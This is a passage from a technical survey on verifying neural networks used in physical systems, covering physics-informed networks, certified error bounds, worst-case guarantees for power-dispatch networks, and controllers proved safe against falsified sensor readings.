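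These tests used large changes, of 50% or more. The suggested rule accepts a network if its minimum lies within 25% of the documented value, so it would miss the 20% rise in diffusivity that shifted the solution by 6.3%. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) offers a finer test, which calculates the best-fitting parameter directly from a formula, estimates the uncertainty, and applies a decision rule calibrated on 300 correctly configured networks. The test's accuracy depends on how closely the network satisfies its own equation, which the defender can measure.

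Both methods recover the value used in training, which may not be the plant's true value. If deposits make a heat exchanger transfer less heat than its documentation states, a network trained on the documented value will still pass. A network trained after an attacker has altered both the settings and the documentation will also pass. Only measurements from the plant can reveal these errors.

A model fitted to measurements can still be wrong if its equation has the wrong form, for instance because it leaves out a process. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (2026) examines networks that learn an unknown coefficient from data under such an equation. The recovered coefficient was wrong by 30 to 31%. Different methods that minimised the same loss arrived at the same wrong value, so their agreement was not evidence that it was correct.

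In *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026), a model with the wrong physics gave both worse predictions and unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Adding a second network to learn the missing part of the equation from sparse, noisy measurements made the model nearly as accurate as one with the correct physics. But an attacker who can falsify those measurements could cause the correction network to learn a false law, which the corrected model would then apply to genuine readings.

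## Can a network's error be bounded for every input?

Attack searches give only a lower limit on a network's worst error, while a verifier gives an upper limit by passing whole ranges of values through the network instead of trying inputs one at a time.

### A network with two neurons

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x between −1 and 1, the function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) therefore equals x + 1 when x is negative and 1 otherwise, so its true range is 0 to 1. Nobody can work out the range of a network with thousands of neurons this way, so a verifier has to compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain it.

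The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does the output of the first neuron. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 2], which contains every possible output but is three times as wide as the true range. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons receive the same x. An output of −1, for example, would require x to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

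Linear bounds keep that fact by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. Here x + 1 is never negative, so the first neuron is simply x + 1. The second can be on or off. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Putting these lines into f gives:

- f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0
- f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x, which is never above 2 − α

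With α = 0 the result is [0, 2], and with α = 1 it is the exact range, [0, 1]. Every α in between also gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best slope without risking a false proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for large networks. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the input is left. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

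If the bound is too wide, the verifier can split the input set. The second neuron is always off below x = 0 and always on above it, so one split at zero makes the linear bounds exact for any α. Interval bounds improve much more slowly. To the right of zero, they give [1 − w, 1 + w] on a piece of width w, so proving that f never exceeds 1.1 there takes ten pieces.

The verifier splits only the pieces it has not yet settled, and it can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. But if a network takes the 22 continuous measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process as inputs, halving the range of every input once gives about 4 million pieces. Verifiers therefore split only the input that affects the bound most, or split on whether a particular neuron is on or off.

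Integer programming avoids the looseness. It gives each uncertain neuron a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For the second neuron, with output z, the constraints are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ b and z ≤ x + 1 − b. Setting b = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces z to equal x. A solver then finds that the maximum of f under these constraints is exactly 1, along with an input that produces it. A network with 60 uncertain neurons has 2⁶⁰ on/off combinations, about a billion billion. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but the time needed can still grow exponentially with the number of uncertain neurons.

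### Verified, falsified and unknown

A verifier needs a definite claim to check, and it can return one of three verdicts.

| Claim | Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| f never exceeds 1.5 | Linear bounds, α = 1 | Verified | The upper bound is 1 |
| f never exceeds 0.9 | Any search | Falsified | x = 0.5 gives 1 |
| f never exceeds 1.5 | Intervals | Unknown | The upper bound is 2, but no input exceeds 1.5 |

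A "falsified" verdict comes with an input that breaks the claim, which an engineer can inspect and add to the training data. An "unknown" verdict is not evidence of danger, since the claim in the last row is true. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe begins with an ordinary attack search, because a counterexample quickly disproves the claim. If the search finds none, the verifier computes one set of linear bounds, then splits until it reaches a verdict or a time limit. The same procedure can check a controller's stability conditions, which are also inequalities that must hold over a whole set of states.

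### Bounding a physics residual everywhere

For a PINN, the natural quantity to bound is the physics residual. As the staircase-shaped curve showed, a small residual at the sampled points doesn't limit the residual elsewhere. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite set of sample points can certify the solution's value at any other point, because a smooth bump can change that value without changing the loss at the sample points. A particular network may be unable to produce that bump, but the loss alone doesn't rule the bump out.

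Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, developed ∂-CROWN to bound the residual over whole regions. The residual contains derivatives of the network, so the calculation has more steps than for an ordinary network:

1. Linear bounds enclose the input to every neuron, as in the small example.
2. The chain rule expresses the network's derivative through its weights and the slopes of its neurons. A tanh neuron has slope 1 − tanh², and ∂-CROWN encloses this curve between straight lines too. Second derivatives need one more round of the same work.
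3. Many equations multiply unknown quantities together. Burgers' equation, for example, contains the fluid's velocity times its own slope. ∂-CROWN encloses each product with flat surfaces called McCormick envelopes.
4. The program splits the region where the gap between the proved bound and the sampled values is widest, and repeats.

The envelopes in the third step work well only when the factors have narrow ranges. If two factors are both 0.5, their product is 0.25. With bounds of 0 and 1 on each factor, the envelope allows any product from 0 to 0.5 at that point. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, it allows only 0.24 to 0.26.

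Eiras and colleagues tested four PINNs, most of them from earlier publications. The networks approximate solutions to Burgers' equation, the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, the Allen–Cahn equation for phase separation in alloys, and a diffusion–sorption equation for pollutants in groundwater. The table gives squared residuals and running times on a laptop.

| Equation | Largest in 10,000 samples | Largest in 1 million samples | Proved upper bound | Time for the proof |
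|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The diffusion–sorption network is the best argument for proving a bound rather than relying on samples. It looks excellent when tested on 10,000 samples. With a million, the largest squared residual is about 19,000 times higher, so the network must violate its equation badly in some small region. The proved bound of 21.34 shows that the violation is not much worse anywhere else, but a network with a certified bound can still be inaccurate.

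For Burgers' equation, the true maximum lies between 0.018 and 0.10, and the proof took about 280,000 seconds. After 10,000 seconds, ∂-CROWN's bound was 13, and the bounds from two older methods were 178 and 2,780. All these bounds are valid for the same network, so a large proved bound may reflect the method and the computing time more than the network.

These networks have only two inputs, time and one position. Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with higher derivatives and for problems that need larger networks. The grid estimators discussed earlier have 236 inputs. Their power-flow residual is easier to bound because it contains no derivatives, but finely splitting the ranges of so many inputs is infeasible.

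### A small residual can allow a large error

If a verifier has proved that a PINN's residual never exceeds 0.01, how far its prediction can be from the true solution depends on the equation.

Let the equation be x′ = −x, and let E be the prediction minus the true solution. The prediction satisfies the equation up to a residual r, so subtracting the true equation gives E′ = −E + r. Existing error decays while the residual adds new error. If the prediction starts at the correct value and r never exceeds 0.01 in size, the size of the error at time t is at most 0.01 × (1 − exp(−t)), which is always below 0.01.

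For x′ = x, the same subtraction gives E′ = E + r, so the error grows faster as it gets larger. The limit on the error becomes 0.01 × (exp(t) − 1), which is about 1.47 at t = 5 and 220 at t = 10, even though the residual is as small as before.

The cooling tank is stable, so a residual of at most 0.1 °C per minute limits its temperature error to 0.1/0.0693, or about 1.4 °C, for as long as the simulation runs. A chemical reaction that speeds up as it heats itself can be unstable. A water tank lies between the two because flow accumulates in its level, so the error can grow steadily, as in the earlier overflow example.

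Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give rules of this kind for linear equations in time and for some others. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, extend the idea to linear equations in space and time. If the network meets the conditions at the edges of the region exactly, their limit on the error is

M·exp(ωt)·ζ₀ + ∫₀ᵗ M·exp(ω(t − s))·ζ(s) ds

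Here ζ₀ bounds the initial error, ζ(s) bounds the residual at time s, and M and ω are constants of the equation. Old errors fade if ω is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive, as in x′ = x. The formula doesn't use the true solution, so an engineer can evaluate it for a plant nobody has simulated by other means.

A formula that bounds the solution error from the residual needs a limit on the residual at every moment. The simpler algorithm for equations in time takes the largest residual at many closely spaced moments, so it could miss a narrow spike like the one in the diffusion–sorption network. ∂-CROWN could supply a limit that also holds between those moments. Most nonlinear equations have no such formula, and Eiras and colleagues offer no guarantee about the solution error. On Burgers' equation, they found that networks with smaller residuals also tended to have smaller errors.

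A large residual doesn't prove a large error either. The Allen–Cahn network had a squared residual of 10.8 but an average solution error of only 0.0079. These limits also apply only to error relative to the solution of the equation the engineer wrote down. The earlier PINN with half the tank's true cooling rate could therefore have a proved error of zero and still predict a temperature 12 °C too high.

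Anwer and colleagues instead certify networks that output values at mesh points, with straight-line interpolation between them, so the solution cannot rise or dip undetected between points. For a linear problem, applying their correction in full gives the same answer as a conventional finite-element solver. They accept that there is no reason to prefer the network for a single problem of this kind, but see it as useful where engineers need answers for many loads or shapes.

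### Worst cases in power dispatch

Guarantees for power grids are more direct, because the quantities that matter are simple limits on equipment. Optimal power flow is the calculation that decides how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading generators or lines. Operators repeat it constantly, so a network that predicts the answer from the demand at every load can save a lot of time. In the studies below, most of which come from one group at the Technical University of Denmark, the verifier usually has to cover every combination in which each demand lies between 60 and 100% of its maximum. This includes any falsified demand readings that stay in that range, even if an attacker coordinates them.

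Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) started with the linear DC model in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*. They compared ordinary networks with PINNs whose loss penalises departures from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are the equations and inequalities that a least-cost solution must satisfy, including power balance and equipment limits. The prediction networks had only 60 hidden neurons, so integer programming could find the exact worst case. The table shows the largest violation of any generator limit and any line limit, in megawatts.

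| Grid | Generators, ordinary | Generators, PINN | Lines, ordinary | Lines, PINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 365 | 133 | 146 | 54 |
| 118 buses | 572 | 209 | 252 | 95 |
| 162 buses | 1,725 | 696 | 1,224 | 475 |

These violations can actually occur. For some pattern of demand within the allowed range, the ordinary network for the 162-bus grid sets a generator's output 1,725 MW outside its limits, which is 24% of the grid's maximum load. Its average violation on test cases was 8.65 MW, about 200 times smaller. On the 118-bus grid, the PINN had a higher average violation than the ordinary network (3.0 against 0.7 MW) but a much lower worst case, so choosing between them by test averages would have favoured the network with the larger worst case.

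The comparison is also some of the best evidence so far that a physics-based loss can limit what an attacker achieves, since it tests networks with and without that loss on the worst possible input. But Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the PINN's loss weights to minimise the worst-case generator violation, an advantage the ordinary network lacked. On the two larger grids, a loss that only penalised generator violations exponentially kept those violations slightly lower than the full set of conditions did, at 177 and 672 MW. So the gain may come mostly from including the generator limits in the loss, and less from the rest of the physics. The PINN's worst-case excess cost also rose on the 162-bus grid, from 58 to 69%.

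### When the equations are quadratic

The full AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes an exact search far harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier study that could not determine the worst line-flow violation on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

They turned to the somewhat simpler question of how far a network that predicts power injections and line currents from the bus voltages can deviate from the true equations. The verifier bounds the largest difference by replacing the exact problem with a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently because it drops the hardest requirements, such as the rule that b must be exactly 0 or 1. The result is a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one.

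Multiplying known inequalities together tightens the bound. If two quantities can't be negative, their product can't be either, and adding that fact as a constraint rules out some impossible solutions. For one network on a 14-bus grid, there are 158,404 such constraints, too many to include. The program therefore adds the few hundred that the current solution violates most, solves again and repeats, and no round can make the bound worse.

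Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared their bounds with those that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found for the exact problem in the same time. On a 200-bus grid, after about 38 minutes for each bound, Gurobi's bounds on the error in active power were on average 949 times as large as theirs. On the 118-bus grid the ratio was only 2.2, and Gurobi did slightly better for reactive power. Both methods were bounding the same error in the same networks, so the 949-fold difference comes entirely from Gurobi's bounds being looser. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis's method uses convex problems that become too large to solve on much bigger grids.

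### Training a network to have a small worst case

Verifying a trained network may reveal a very large worst-case error but does nothing to reduce it. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) proposed using verification results to decide where to collect more training data. Another method from the same group solved integer programs during training, which was too slow for large networks.

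Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, put linear bounds into the training loss instead. These bounds are quick to compute and, like the rest of the loss, differentiable. The researchers trained networks of two designs for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

The "power network" predicts only generator outputs and generator voltages. A conventional power-flow solver then computes the rest of the grid's state iteratively, and linear bounds can't be carried through those iterations. Giraud and colleagues could therefore prove bounds only for the network's own outputs. The "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which fixed formulas give all the currents and powers, so every operating limit can be verified.

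Training the voltage network takes 1,000 passes through the data:

1. For the first 50 passes, the loss contains only the usual errors and penalties at the training examples.
2. From pass 50, it also includes proved upper bounds on the worst voltage and line-current violations over the whole range of demands.
3. From pass 300, it adds the same kind of bound for generator power.
4. At pass 500, the program sets half of the weights to zero, which makes the network easier to verify.

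Voltages and currents come first because power is their product, and McCormick envelopes are tight only when the ranges of the factors are narrow. After pass 300, the program recomputes the envelopes every 50 passes to use the narrower ranges.

### From 53 to 0.35

After training, Giraud and colleagues used the full verifier to find the smallest limit they could prove for each violation. The verifier can only check whether a given limit holds, so they used a binary search to choose which limits to test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the violation is known to be at most 8. The search first tests a limit of 4, which the verifier proves. It then tests 2, but the verifier runs out of time, so it tests 3, which the verifier proves. If the search stops there, the violation is guaranteed to be at most 3. The true value could still be 1, or even 0, because running out of time on 2 does not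 show that the violation can exceed 2.

For the voltage networks, the table shows the proved limits on how far any bus voltage can stray outside its permitted range, in multiples of the standard voltage ("per unit"). The last column gives the largest violation in 5,000 test cases for the networks trained on bounds.

| Grid | Proved limit, ordinary training | Proved limit, training on bounds | Largest in tests |
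|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Giraud and colleagues proved a bound on the violation of every operating limit, on grids of up to 793 buses. They describe all the limits as verified, but they did not prove that the network respects them. On the 793-bus grid, the bound guarantees that no voltage is more than 0.35 per unit outside its range. Grids normally keep voltages within about 5 to 10% of the standard value, so a violation of 0.35 per unit would be a serious emergency, and the bound is too large for operation. They say that it might need to come down further before widespread use.

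Only a few limits were proved to be fully satisfied. On the 57-bus grid, the bound on line-flow violations fell from 10.96 to zero. On the 118-bus grid, the bound on the power network's generator-voltage violations also reached zero. On the 793-bus grid, the line-flow bound fell from 38.33 to 2.12.

### How much of the bound is a real violation?

The true worst case lies between the largest violation found and the smallest limit proved. For voltages on the 793-bus grid, training on bounds narrowed this range from 0.01–53 to 0.05–0.35. The largest violation found in tests rose, so the results don't show that the network's true worst case improved. They do show that a useful limit can now be proved, and most of the drop from 53 probably came from the limit moving closer to the true worst case.

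On the 300-bus grid, the voltage network trained on bounds still broke a generator's active-power limit by 3.70 per unit in the tests. The proven upper bound on this violation was 17.2, so the true worst case is at least a fifth of the bound. The remaining gap could come from larger violations that the tests missed, a loose bound, or both.

Giraud and colleagues tested how loose their bounds were by shrinking the range of demands towards a single pattern. Nearly all the bounds for the power networks fell to about zero, but large bounds remained for the voltage networks even when the range was tiny. They attribute this to the quadratic formulas and to the time limits, which were 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. More computing time would probably reduce some of the looseness.

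The grid's physics makes the problem worse, because some lines have very little electrical resistance to changes in current. In one extreme case, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50. A verifier that allows for small voltage errors must therefore allow for huge current errors, and a network that actually makes those small voltage errors will also get the current wrong.

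The loss uses the mean of the bounds, so training may leave one component with a far worse bound than the rest. On the 118-bus grid, the proved bound on the violation was below 0.5% of the generator's capacity for over 70% of the generator limits, but it was 10.8% for one generator.

Some violations are easy to correct. If the neural network's output for a generator is above what the generator can produce, a line of code can lower it to the maximum. Voltages and line flows can't be capped this way, because nobody sets them directly. Capping a generator's output also means the missing power has to come from elsewhere, which changes the flows that the verifier had bounded.

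Training on bounds took 28 hours instead of 20 on the 793-bus grid and reduced accuracy somewhat. A network's predicted voltages imply a demand at each load, which should equal the demand in its input. The average match at individual loads fell from 89.5 to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0% for reactive power. The proof covers the currents and powers implied by the predicted voltages. If those voltages correspond to a somewhat different pattern of demand, the currents and powers in the real grid will not exactly match the ones the proof covers.

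### Proved limits and false demand readings

An attacker who falsifies demand readings can't push a verified network beyond its proved bounds as long as the readings stay within the verified range, and a simple check can reject readings outside that range. Together, the proof and the check give protection that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, provided that rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic haven't invalidated the bounds.

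This protection is complete for generator settings, because the network outputs them directly and the limits proved for them hold whether the readings are true or false. It is weaker for line flows, which depend on the true demand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a line can carry 100 MW to a town that uses 120 MW, and that a local generator can supply the difference. If an attacker lowers the town's reading to 90 MW, the network may leave the local generator off. The proof would still be correct for the demand the network was given, but the line would actually carry 120 MW, 20 MW over its limit.

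## How is a controller proved safe under bounded perturbation?

A verifier can bound a neural controller's action in response to any single false reading. In a closed loop, the attacker can also falsify every later reading, and the resulting errors may decay or accumulate, depending on both the plant and the network.

### Why a bound on one action proves little

Let x be the amount by which some quantity, such as a reactor's temperature, differs from its setpoint, in scaled units. Without control, x grows by 10% at every time step. The controller reads x + δ, where the attacker chooses δ and can make it at most 0.1 in size. With x⁺ for the next state and g for the controller's gain (how strongly it reacts), the closed loop is:

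- x⁺ = 1.1x + u
- u = −g(x + δ)

Together these give x⁺ = (1.1 − g)x − gδ. The false reading changes each action by at most 0.1g. The table shows how far from the setpoint the attacker can eventually hold the plant.

| Gain g | Largest error in one action | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Ranking these controllers by the error in one action reverses their correct order. With a gain of 0.1, the loop becomes x⁺ = x − 0.1δ, so an attacker who always lowers the reading by 0.1 raises the plant's state by 0.01 at every step, without limit.

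With a gain of 0.6, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.6δ, so the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.06 when the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.1. If |x| is at most 0.12, the next deviation is at most 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so the plant stays within 0.12 under any such attack. If x starts at 1, the limits for the next three steps are 0.56, 0.34 and 0.23, and the excess over 0.12 halves at each step. No limit below 0.12 would hold, because an attacker who always lowers the reading by 0.1 can keep the plant at 0.12 while the reading is only 0.02.

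Simulating the whole loop is a better test than checking single actions, but a short simulation can miss instability that appears later. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, report that many of the networks they trained on a balancing task earned perfect scores during training but became unstable in longer simulations.

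### Invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. With a gain of 0.6, |x| ≤ 0.12 is invariant under the attack, but |x| ≤ 0.1 is not, because the attacker can move the plant from 0.1 to 0.11. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that the plant can't leave it in one step from any state inside. If the set also lies entirely within the plant's safe limits, a plant that starts in the set stays safe for all time.

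The shape of the set matters when there are several state variables. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) gives the example of an object whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, with a controller that sets the force. No controller can make this square invariant, because at the corner where both values are 1, the object is at its position limit and still moving outwards, and a force takes time to stop it. If the sum of position and velocity must also stay between −1 and 1, this corner and the opposite one are excluded, and a simple controller makes the remaining six-sided region invariant.

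One way to find such sets is to use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step when there is no perturbation. For a suitable level ρ, the set of states with V ≤ ρ is then invariant, and every state in it moves towards the setpoint. For the scalar plant, V = |x| works, because without an attack |x| halves at every step.

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It must not fall faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, so it can't fall at the edge. If a temperature T must never exceed 60 °C, one choice is h = 60 − T. With α = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute at 50 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 59 °C, and it may not rise at 60 °C. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function doesn't require the plant to approach its setpoint.

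### The condition under attack

While an attack continues, V can't keep falling to zero. Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

Here w is the perturbation, κ is the fraction of V that the controller removes in one step, and ψ(w) is the most that the perturbation can add to V. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, then the set V ≤ ρ is invariant when v/κ ≤ ρ. At the edge of the set, the controller removes κρ and the perturbation adds at most v, which is no more than κρ.

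For the scalar plant with a gain of 0.6 and V = |x|, the perturbation w is the false part of the reading, δ. The controller removes half of V at each step, so κ = 0.5. The attacker adds at most 0.6|δ| to V, so v = 0.06 and v/κ = 0.12, as before. If the plant is safe up to |x| = 0.5, v can be as high as 0.25, so the controller tolerates |δ| up to about 0.42.

Real equipment also limits how large ρ can be. Suppose the actuator can change x by at most 0.05 per step. From x = 0.6, the plant drifts to 0.66 and the actuator can only bring it back to 0.61, so x keeps growing even without an attack. No certificate for this plant can include states beyond 0.5.

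Verifiers usually take a box as their input set, but the set V ≤ ρ often has curved edges. Li and colleagues handle this by checking every combination of state and perturbation in a larger box. Each combination has to meet at least one of three conditions:

- V(x) is above ρ, so the state is outside the set.
- ψ(w) is above v, so the perturbation is larger than the proof allows.
- V satisfies the inequality and the next state is still in the box.

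Requiring V to satisfy the inequality throughout the box would be simpler but would often fail even when a valid certificate exists for the smaller set.

### False readings and forces on the plant

Many certificates concern disturbances that act on the plant itself, such as friction or a gust of wind. Suppose the readings are accurate but an outside force adds a disturbance w, of size at most 0.1, to x at every step. With a gain of 0.6, x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and x stays within 0.2 of zero. If the same error is in the reading instead, x stays within 0.12, because the controller multiplies the error by 0.6.

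With a gain of 1.6, the loop without perturbations is x⁺ = −0.5x. The plant still stays within 0.2 under the force, but a false reading of 0.1 can now move it by up to 0.32, which is 2.7 times as far as with the lower gain. A certificate against forces therefore doesn't by itself show how well a controller withstands false readings.

A certificate for disturbance forces can be converted into one for false readings. If π is the controller and x is the true state, a reading that is off by δ has the same effect as adding π(x + δ) − π(x) to the true action. A verifier can bound this difference for all states in the set and all allowed δ. If the bound is within the force that the certificate covers, the certificate covers the false readings too. For the scalar plant with a gain of 0.6, a certificate for forces up to 0.1 covers reading errors up to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. For a network that reacts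 steeply to its input, the same certificate may cover only very small reading errors.

### Readings that are false at every step

Wang, Weng and Daniel certified a controller directly against an attacker who changes a sensor reading at every step, forever. Their method works as follows:

1. Assume that no reading ever exceeds a certain size.
2. Use a verifier to bound the network's action for all readings up to that size.
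3. Use the plant's linear equations to find the largest readings that those actions and the attack can produce together.
4. If those readings are within the assumed size, the proof is complete. If not, assume a larger size and start again.

In an unstable plant, the effect of past actions would grow without limit in the third step. The method therefore splits the network's action into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder, and the verifier bounds only the remainder.

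Suppose the scalar plant has a neural controller whose action differs from −0.6 times the reading by at most a tenth of the reading. Assume that readings never exceed 0.28. The difference is then at most 0.028 and the attack contributes at most 0.06, so the plant receives a push of at most 0.088 per step. Each push halves at every later step, so their combined effect never exceeds 0.176. Adding the attack's sensor error of 0.1 gives a reading of at most 0.276, which is within the assumed limit. The plant therefore never moves more than 0.176 from its setpoint. An assumed limit of 0.2 would not work, because the same calculation gives readings of up to 0.26.

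Wang, Weng and Daniel tested the method on a cart-pole, a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. It has four state variables, and the attacker falsified the reading of the pole's angle. They used a linear approximation of the equations and a small network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They could certify that the pole would stay within 0.7° of upright if the error in the reading was at most 0.074°. An older method, which uses one limit on the steepness of the whole network, could certify this only for errors up to 0.014°. The new method also works when the controller rounds its output to fixed levels, which the older one can't handle because a jump between levels is infinitely steep.

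They also designed an attack that times its perturbations to match the loop's natural oscillation. In the scalar plant with a gain of 1.6, the deviation from the setpoint changes sign at every step when there is no attack. A constant error of 0.1 in the sensor reading holds the plant only 0.107 from the setpoint, but matching the oscillation by switching the error's sign at every step pushes the deviation to 0.32.

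On the cart-pole, random false readings of up to 0.07° moved the pole by at most 0.073° in a million steps. The designed attack, with the same limit, moved it by 0.44° within 2,500 steps. The certificate guarantees at most 0.7° for this attack, so the true worst case lies between 0.44° and 0.7°. The certified bound is reasonably tight, but the random test underestimated the worst-case movement by a factor of at least six.

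### Following every possible state

A controller can be proved safe without an invariant set if the plant only has to run safely for a limited time, as a reactor does during one batch. A program can compute a box that contains every state the plant could reach in one step, then start from that box to compute the next one. These boxes are called reachable sets, although they usually include some states the plant can't reach.

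The program has to treat the plant and controller as one function. For the scalar plant with a gain of 0.6, starting anywhere in |x| ≤ 1, the true limits after one, two and three steps are 0.56, 0.34 and 0.23. A program that bounds the two parts separately has to allow for the plant drifting up to 1.1 while the controller pushes it up by another 0.66, although the real controller would push it down. Its limits are 1.76 after one step and 5.2 after three. Li and colleagues avoid most of this error by applying linear bounds to the whole loop.

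Even good bounds are slightly too wide, and the excess carries over from each step to the next, so the boxes may grow over a long run. The result also covers only the computed steps, unless a new box fits inside the one it came from, which makes the earlier box an invariant set. Here, every state with |x| ≤ 1 moves to a state with |x| ≤ 0.56, so computing one step is enough to prove that |x| ≤ 1 is invariant.

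Harapanahalli and Coogan list seven tools that compute reachable sets for neural controllers. They know of none that can differentiate the result, which a training program would need to do to improve the controller.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for a complicated plant, so researchers often use a second neural network for V and train it together with the controller. Training makes the condition hold at sampled states. A verifier then searches for a counterexample, a state where the condition fails. If the verifier finds one, it adds that state to the training data and training resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists or when time runs out.

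For the scalar plant, suppose the goal is to keep |x| within 0.15 and training starts with a gain of 0.2. The verifier finds that from x = 0.15, a false reading of 0.05 leads to x = 0.155. Training on this case raises the gain, and once it reaches 0.3 no counterexample remains.

According to Li and colleagues, this procedure often needs a specially prepared starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. The alternative is to put the verifier's bounds into the training loss, as Giraud and colleagues did for power dispatch. The program divides the states into boxes, penalises each box where the bound fails, and splits the boxes that training can't fix. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

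*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) adds perturbations to the counterexample method. Its certificate combines the Lyapunov and barrier ideas for a plant that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. V must be low at all starting states and higher at all unsafe ones, and it must fall by at least a fixed margin at every step until the plant reaches the goal. In the robust version, V must fall by that margin even if the next state is displaced by up to d in every state variable.

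Limiting the steepness of V helps prove safety under larger displacements. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, a displacement of d can raise it by at most L·d. So if V normally falls by ε, it still falls under any displacement smaller than ε/L. Wang, Wu and Singh compared this approach with searching for the worst displacement during training and with requiring a larger fall at the training states. The table gives the largest displacement that a verifier could prove safe.

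| Training | Pendulum, 2 states | Docking, 4 states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Search for the worst displacement | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |
| Larger required fall | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| Limited steepness | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |

The pendulum is a standard exercise in balancing a rod, and docking is a simplified spacecraft manoeuvre. Each run of training and verification could take up to 12 hours. For the pendulum, ε was 0.005 and the steepness limit was 3, so the formula alone would guarantee a perturbation bound of only about 0.001. The verifier proved a bound of 0.0084 by checking the robust condition directly.

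In simulation, the ordinary pendulum controller reached its goal in every trial with random displacements of up to 0.05. When an attacker chose the displacements, the same controller succeeded in only 72% of trials with a limit of 0.005. The controllers with limited steepness succeeded in all trials at 0.005 and in 70% at 0.01, just above their certified limit. Controllers trained by searching for bad displacements did better at 0.01 (89%), but they generalised poorly on the docking task, where they succeeded in 17% of trials at 0.05, five times the size used in training. At that size, ordinary controllers succeeded in 34% of trials and those with limited steepness in 83%.

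These displacements change the plant's true state, which the controller then observes correctly. Wang, Wu and Singh note that their method doesn't cover false observations.

### Checking the faces of a region

Splitting a box into small pieces becomes impractical with many state variables. Harapanahalli and Coogan avoid this splitting by choosing a region with flat faces, called a polytope, and computing one bound per face. If the bounds show that the plant doesn't move outwards at any point on any face, the region is invariant. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every training step, and the loss penalises each face where the bound still allows outward motion.

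The largest example is a simulated line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables. The polytope has 168 faces, so each check takes only 168 bounds. Setup and training took about 25 minutes. The certificate holds even if each vehicle's acceleration differs from the commanded value by up to 10%, independently and at every moment. It therefore covers an attacker who scales the commands by up to 10%, but not one who replaces them, as Stuxnet did. The vehicles have simple equations and share one control network, which probably makes this example easier than a chemical plant with the same number of variables.

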